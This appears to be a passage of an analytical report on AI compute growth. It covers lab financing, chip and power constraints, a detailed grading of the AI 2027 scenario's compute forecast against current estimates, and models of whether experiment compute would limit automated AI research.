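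Suppliers make these loans safer. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Google gives similar support if Fluidstack, which rents the data centres and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying. Broadcom and Google both earn more when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of equipment debt lacks that support and pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last.

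Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The best argument for this is that lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly. Anthropic's revenue has since reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August.

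The case is weaker for the amounts labs will need next. The two sets of loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 10 GW OpenAI would have to add by the end of 2027 would cost $450 billion, nine times the debt in the case study. Lenders also accepted direct exposure to Anthropic on only 13% of the equipment debt. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. If Broadcom supported all of it on similar terms, it could owe more than $500 billion in a crisis, although its exposure would shrink as the labs paid their leases. Investors would then have to judge whether Broadcom could pay.

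Investors' enthusiasm also varies. In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. The labs' own caution can change just as fast. Key Context recounts that in December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". Eleven months later, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments.

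### Reading the $895 billion

That total covers purchase commitments and leases. A week earlier, Forlini had reported a much lower figure of $542 to $567 billion based on the first version of the prospectus, made up of $417 billion for agreements starting in 2026 or 2027 and $125 to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Rijo explains that the first version left the overall total blank, so the $330 billion difference does not mean that Anthropic committed that much more in a week. The commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose by only $6.8 billion between the two versions.

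Anthropic's compute in a given year is hard to estimate from its spending commitments, because some agreements last one year and others last 20. Spread evenly over ten years, $895 billion would be about $90 billion a year, a little over twice Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate. The payments probably won't be even, because the equipment leases last five years and Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, end in 2029.

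Even so, Anthropic's contracts, which run for up to two decades, would cover only about two and a half years of compute spending at the current pace of growth. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter annual rate of about $40 billion, it would total another $895 billion by early 2029. Unless Anthropic signs far larger contracts, the growth in its compute spending will slow.

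### Chips, power and construction time

Extra spending can't immediately increase chip production. In 2025, the limits on AI chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one component, and the memory itself, according to Epoch AI. Factories could have made more processor dies. In a shortage, extra spending partly raises prices instead of output, and the 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 suggests this happened. You thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the rise. If so, each lab's attempt to increase its computing power faster than the world's total made the other's growth more expensive.

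Better chips can relieve the shortage, but they arrive irregularly. According to Epoch AI, computing per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced its Hoppers. The average improvement of 49% a year is therefore a poor guide to any single year. A forecast for 2027 depends on how quickly Nvidia can ship its Rubin chips in volume, and a delay of two quarters could make the trend seem to have ended.

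Power has grown more slowly than computing because chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing has doubled every seven. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the power of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every year, which would bring the largest to 9 GW in 2030. The single-site record would reach 9 GW by mid-2029 if it kept doubling every ten months from about 1 GW in late 2026.

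A site of that size would need as much power as several large nuclear plants, and a lab may never want one if it can train across smaller sites. Total power is the more serious constraint, since splitting a fleet among ten sites does not reduce the power it draws. Epoch AI examined power and other possible bottlenecks in a study of growth to 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned, and judged that each could probably be overcome. That may well be right for power, because companies can install gas turbines beside a data centre, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, instead of waiting for a grid connection.

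Forecasts for the next two years are more reliable than later ones because large sites take a long time to build. Most of the large sites that will run in 2028 are already under construction or have permits, so an analyst can count them and allow for delays. Few of the sites for 2029 and beyond have reached that stage, so forecasts for those years have to rely on growth rates and on guesses about how much money investors will provide.

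## The AI 2027 compute forecast and its record

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast that the scenario uses to set the size of OpenBrain's chip fleet and training runs. Few public forecasts cover everything from chip production to the experiments inside a lab, and enough time has passed to check much of this one. Dean considered his estimates of world chip supply and companies' shares "uncertain but informed", but described his estimate of how the lab divides its chips as a best guess that depends on the rest of the scenario.

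### World supply and the leader's share

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. The rate combines better chips with more chips:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

The annual growth factor of 1.35 is Epoch AI's historical trend in computing speed per area of silicon. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans for Rubin, which was to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per area over three years, or 1.35-fold a year.

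The 1.65 figure depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Dean expected to be the bottlenecks. Suppliers planned to expand capacity about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought they would exceed these plans by doubling capacity each year, but that newer designs, which are harder to make, would reduce the yearly growth by a factor of 1.2. Silicon wafer supply did not limit production before 2028 in this forecast, because AI chips had used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023.

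Dean estimated from OpenAI's costs that it ended 2024 with 460,000 H100e, about 5% of the world's 8.5 million. If OpenAI stayed in the lead, its share would reach 20% by the end of 2027, because fast-growing revenue would let the top labs crowd out smaller users. That is growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year in the share, which gives:

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold growth a year in the leader's fleet

Over three years this comes to about 40-fold, or 18 million H100e.

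### How OpenBrain divides its chips

The table shows how Dean divided the leader's fleet, which averages 250,000 H100e in 2024 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | H100e in 2024 | H100e in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24% | 16% | 1% | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Post-training | 16% | 24% | 19% | 40,000 | 2.9 million |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
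| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
| AI models doing research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 2,500 | 0.9 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 83,000 | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring other models | 2% | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 0.6 million |

OpenBrain pretrains one very large model in 2026 and spends 2027 training it further, so post-training takes 95% of the training compute by late 2027. Post-training's share of the whole fleet still stops growing, partly because OpenBrain is reluctant to copy the model to more sites, where someone could steal it. Generating synthetic data keeps using at least a fifth of the fleet because post-training needs a steady supply of it.

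In the forecast, the share of compute for experiments grows the most because, once AI models can do researchers' work, OpenBrain has far more ideas and code than it has chips to test them on. The share for running those models stops at 6%, since additional AI researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. The share for serving customers falls because OpenBrain delays releasing its best models and uses them internally, though the number of chips serving customers still grows more than 20-fold.

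### From chips to training runs

To calculate the size of a training run, Dean multiplied the world's stock by the leader's share, the share used for training, the H100's 16-bit speed (rounded to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), a utilisation of 40% and the length of the run. Agent-1, OpenBrain's second model, trains for about seven months, or 18.1 million seconds:

18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100e

650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 18.1 million ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

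Dean gives 4 × 10²⁷. The full series is as follows.

| Model | Training period | H100e used | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 0.24 million | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 0.65 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 2.3 million | a further 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 2.9 million | a further 10²⁸ |

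The formula reproduces every row fairly well except the first, where it gives 1.7 × 10²⁷. The utilisation is also inconsistent, because Dean used 30% instead of 40% to calculate the lab's total budget in FLOP.

A more important assumption is that all the chips set aside for training work on a single model for most of a year. Agent-2 trains for about 11 months, which is longer than the economic limit of nearly nine months.

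### The forecast against current estimates

Most of the figures can be compared directly. Dean measured chips by a US export-control metric that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the main chips, this metric gives the same H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's method. Dean's estimate of the world stock counts chips produced, so the right comparison is with chips sold rather than the smaller number that were running.

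| Quantity | Forecast | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Leader's fleet, end of 2024 | 0.46 million H100e | 0.39 million |
| Leader's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| Leader's compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
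| Largest run finished by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest run finished by September 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Customers' share of compute, 2024 | 33% | 26 to 32% |
| Customers' share of compute, 2025 | 30% | 54% |

(OpenAI is the leader in these comparisons. Dean gives two different spending figures for 2025 in two parts of the forecast.)

Dean's forecast of the world total for 2025 was only 10% too low, because two larger errors mostly cancelled out. Dean overestimated the initial stock of chips but expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it tripled. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, the forecast for the end of 2026 will be further off, at 40 million H100e compared with an actual stock of about 53 million. The main reason is probably that Dean underestimated spending. The forecast had AI data centre spending reaching $1 trillion a year in 2027, but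 the industry was already close to that rate in 2026.

Dean also overestimated the initial size of OpenAI's fleet by about 19% and underestimated its growth in 2025, which was 4.5-fold rather than the forecast 3.4-fold. But Dean correctly predicted that the fleet's share of all chips sold would grow 1.5-fold, as it rose from 5.8% to 8.7%.

*AI 2027* and its compute supplement give different figures for OpenBrain's fleet. The story gave OpenBrain 2.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI had almost exactly that much power but 30% fewer H100e, because *AI 2027* assumed too little electricity per chip. Dean's supplement allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 and its share of the data centre, but the computing equipment alone uses about 1,450 watts per H100.

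This error was much larger for the world as a whole. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts. The error also affects the forecast for 2027, when OpenBrain has around 10 gigawatts. OpenAI could reach 12 gigawatts under its plans, but that would support about 14 million H100e, compared with Dean's 18 million.

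Forecasts for some other labs were worse. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, which would have given it about 1.5 million. It actually had around 0.6 million, and its Memphis sites passed 1.5 million only in 2026, when it was renting much of that capacity to others. Dean also estimated that Anthropic had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 209,000.

### Why the training runs were too large

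AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about training runs. It forecast that Agent-0 would finish training in May 2025, but GPT-6 Astra, released 16 months after that date, was probably about the same size. Astra was three to seven times smaller than Agent-1, even though OpenAI's fleet in mid-2026 was around twice the size of the fleet that trains Agent-1 in the forecast.

A shortage of chips therefore can't explain the miss. Dean assumed the largest run would use 40% of the leader's fleet, whereas Astra used only 7 or 8% of OpenAI's and probably ran for less time than Agent-1.

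Part of the difference comes from how training compute is defined. Dean's 40% covers all of a lab's training, but the forecast assigns it all to one model. OpenAI trained several models in the same period, so its total training compute was closer to the forecast than its largest run was. But AI 2027 uses the number to determine how capable the next model is, which depends on the compute used to train that one model.

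Agent-2 also looks out of reach. It has 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, while the best guess for the largest run by mid-2027 seems to be a few times 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. Starting from Grok 4, that rate would give around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2027, a quarter of Dean's figure. Dean forecast training runs well above the trend that other forecasters were extending at the time, although his forecast of chip supply was below it.

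### Research and customer use

Dean put research, including training, synthetic data, experiments and AI models doing research, at 65% of the leading lab's compute in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The 2024 figure was close, since OpenAI's accounts suggest 68 to 74%. The 2025 figure was much too high, because serving customers took more than half of OpenAI's compute that year.

This error made the forecast of research compute too high, even though the forecast of the whole fleet was accurate. In Dean's forecast, the leading lab has an average of 680,000 H100e for research in 2025. OpenAI's whole fleet averaged about 900,000 H100e if it grew steadily, and 46% of that is 414,000, assuming chips for research and chips for serving customers cost about the same. OpenAI therefore had about 40% less research compute than the forecast implied.

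Anthropic's accounts fit the forecast better. Research apparently took more than two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and Dean forecast 70% for that year. The leader in AI 2027 is whichever company is ahead, so Anthropic would be a fair comparison for 2026, but its fleet was smaller than OpenAI's.

The forecast's 4% share for experiments in 2024 is almost certainly too low. OpenAI's research other than final training runs took about 66% of its compute that year. Subtracting Dean's shares for synthetic data and AI models doing research leaves 45% for experiments, trial runs and unreleased models. For experiments to have taken only 4%, OpenAI would have had to use around 40% of its compute for large runs that never led to a released model. Dean's description of the year doesn't support that, because the one large run it includes took only half of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in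 the forecast's pretraining share.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its view

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It found that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no lab had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that Grok 4 used about twice as much compute as GPT-4.5.

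The predictions about compute did better than those about most other subjects. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the overall pace to between 75% and 84%.

The AI Futures Project expected compute growth to slow from this pace. Slowing the scenario to 65% speed, with no other changes, would put the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After also accounting for slower growth in training compute and research staff, the project moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

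By then the group had replaced its original timelines model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows growth in compute to slow as the industry reaches limits on chip production, investment and energy. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, but mainly because it assumes that partial automation speeds up research less.

The group's next assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. The group dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 from this comparison, so the new estimate does not reassess Dean's forecast. The model's projections of compute and staff dated from the previous December, and one of the three forecasters had since become more optimistic about investment in AI.

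One change to the model does concern compute. In the earlier version, a lab benefited from a better training method immediately, whereas in the new one it must first spend time and chips training a model with that method. This change made very fast progress after automation less likely in the model.

According to the update, 12% is still a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute, which is roughly Dean's figure. The share depends on the unit. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100e, because China's chips do less computing per watt. Dean's forecast was in H100e, so 12% now looks too high, though his forecast also included chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia and Singapore.

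### Other forecasters on the limits to supply

Europe 2031 based its compute projection on the AI Futures Project's, which reached 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold. Its projection is lower mainly because the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, is limited. It assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, the chips made from 2026 to 2031 could draw 390 to 430 gigawatts, only slightly more than the projected 370.

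This disagreement is smaller than it seems. Dean also expected wafer production to become a limit after 2027, slowing growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year. And if computing per watt keeps rising 40% a year, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would still mean 1.75-fold growth in H100e.

The limit may have arrived earlier than Dean expected. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that company leaders consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck, and quoted a Broadcom executive on the constraints at TSMC. TSMC packages chips as well as making wafers, so the report does not necessarily contradict Dean, who expected packaging to be scarce. Production has grown faster than Dean predicted, which suggests that the forecast underestimated how quickly manufacturers could expand.

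Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a different argument for slower growth, which assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds a year to the time between planning a cluster and using it. Under that assumption, a cluster that a simple extrapolation puts around 2030 would arrive around 2035. Dean forecast that the leader's fleet would grow 40-fold in three years, or 1.6 tenfold increases, so this rule would delay the last of those chips by about 19 months. The fleet has shown no such delay so far.

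Epoch AI added that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their fleets. OpenAI seems to have given a smaller share to GPT-6 Astra.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

The forecast's claims about automated research start with the 6% of OpenBrain's compute that runs AI models as researchers. Memory limits this work more than arithmetic does, so Dean measured it in memory bandwidth and assumed that OpenBrain would design its own inference chip by 2027. This hypothetical chip would have 100 times the computing speed of an H100, 200 times its memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory.

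A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes of a chip's memory if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the caches of 440 simultaneous copies. A thousand of these chips could therefore run 440,000 copies, each generating 45 tokens per second. Alternatively, OpenBrain could split the model across groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

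OpenBrain chooses something in between, with 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 at the end of the year. These numbers depend on a chip that did not exist and whose specifications are inconsistent, since the 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each in Dean's notes total only 8.6 terabytes. This error hardly affects the argument, because even a tenth as many copies would far outnumber any lab's research staff. It is harder to tell whether so many copies would have enough chips for their experiments.

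### Whether experiments would be the bottleneck

AI 2027 measures the effect of automation with a "progress multiplier", the ratio of the speed of algorithmic progress to the speed human researchers would achieve alone. Dean's tables show how this multiplier and OpenBrain's experiment compute change during 2027.

| Quarter of 2027 | Compute for experiments, million H100e | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
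| First | 1.0 | 4 |
| Second | 1.9 | 10 |
| Third | 3.4 | 50 |
| Fourth | 5.3 | 2,000 |

Experiment compute grows a little over fivefold while the multiplier grows 500-fold, so nearly all the acceleration has to come from getting more progress out of each experiment. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates the time between milestones, even assumes no increase in training compute. A strict limit on what researchers can learn from a given number of chips would refute the scenario's claims about 2027, while a smaller number of chips would not by itself.

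The multiplier also applies only to progress from better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

Economists often describe a bottleneck like this with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is experiment compute, both relative to today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the result. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, where unlimited AI researchers using today's compute would speed up progress by a factor of about 30. With the equal weights in the formula above, the exact ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling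 would be about 6.

On this view, the multipliers of 4 and 10 in early 2027 are possible, but 50 and 2,000 are not. However, OpenBrain has far more compute than is available today. In Dean's forecast, its experiment compute is 525 times higher in late 2027 than in 2024. If 2024 is the starting point and the number of human researchers stays the same, the ceiling on the multiplier rises to about 1,800, because each human researcher would have far more chips than they could use well.

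This result depends on the doubtful 4% figure for 2024. If experiments already took 35% of the leader's compute that year, experiment compute grows only as fast as the leader's total compute, by a factor of 60, and the ceiling falls to about 370. The formula would then allow the multiplier of 50 but not the final one of 2,000. These ceilings assume unlimited labour, so the actual speed-up would be lower.

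In a more pessimistic model by Whitfill and colleagues, better methods depend so closely on compute that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete). Trammell (2026) adds in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling every input to research, including compute, need not double progress, because two teams with the same resources may make the same discovery. Hundreds of thousands of copies of one model seem especially likely to have the same ideas.

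The main counterargument is that good researchers learn more from each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and interpret results. In the model, better coding helps less and less once experiments are the bottleneck, but better taste keeps speeding up progress on the same chips. Its results range from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that fades until the lab gets more compute. The outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

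A lab could also move to kinds of research that need fewer chips. More efficient training methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they help less if the lab has to test its ideas on models nearly as large as its largest one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* shows that software progress could in principle accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute for experiments. In its model, better software provides more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much each increase in research effort improves the software, which nobody has measured under these conditions.

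Early evidence supports a partial bottleneck. When Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed, the AI Futures Project concluded that overall research had sped up by much less, because faster coding does not provide more chips for experiments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the staff's average estimate had risen to fourfold by April 2026, but suggests that this overstates the effect. These surveys measure help with coding, so they provide little evidence about research taste, on which the scenario's largest multipliers depend.
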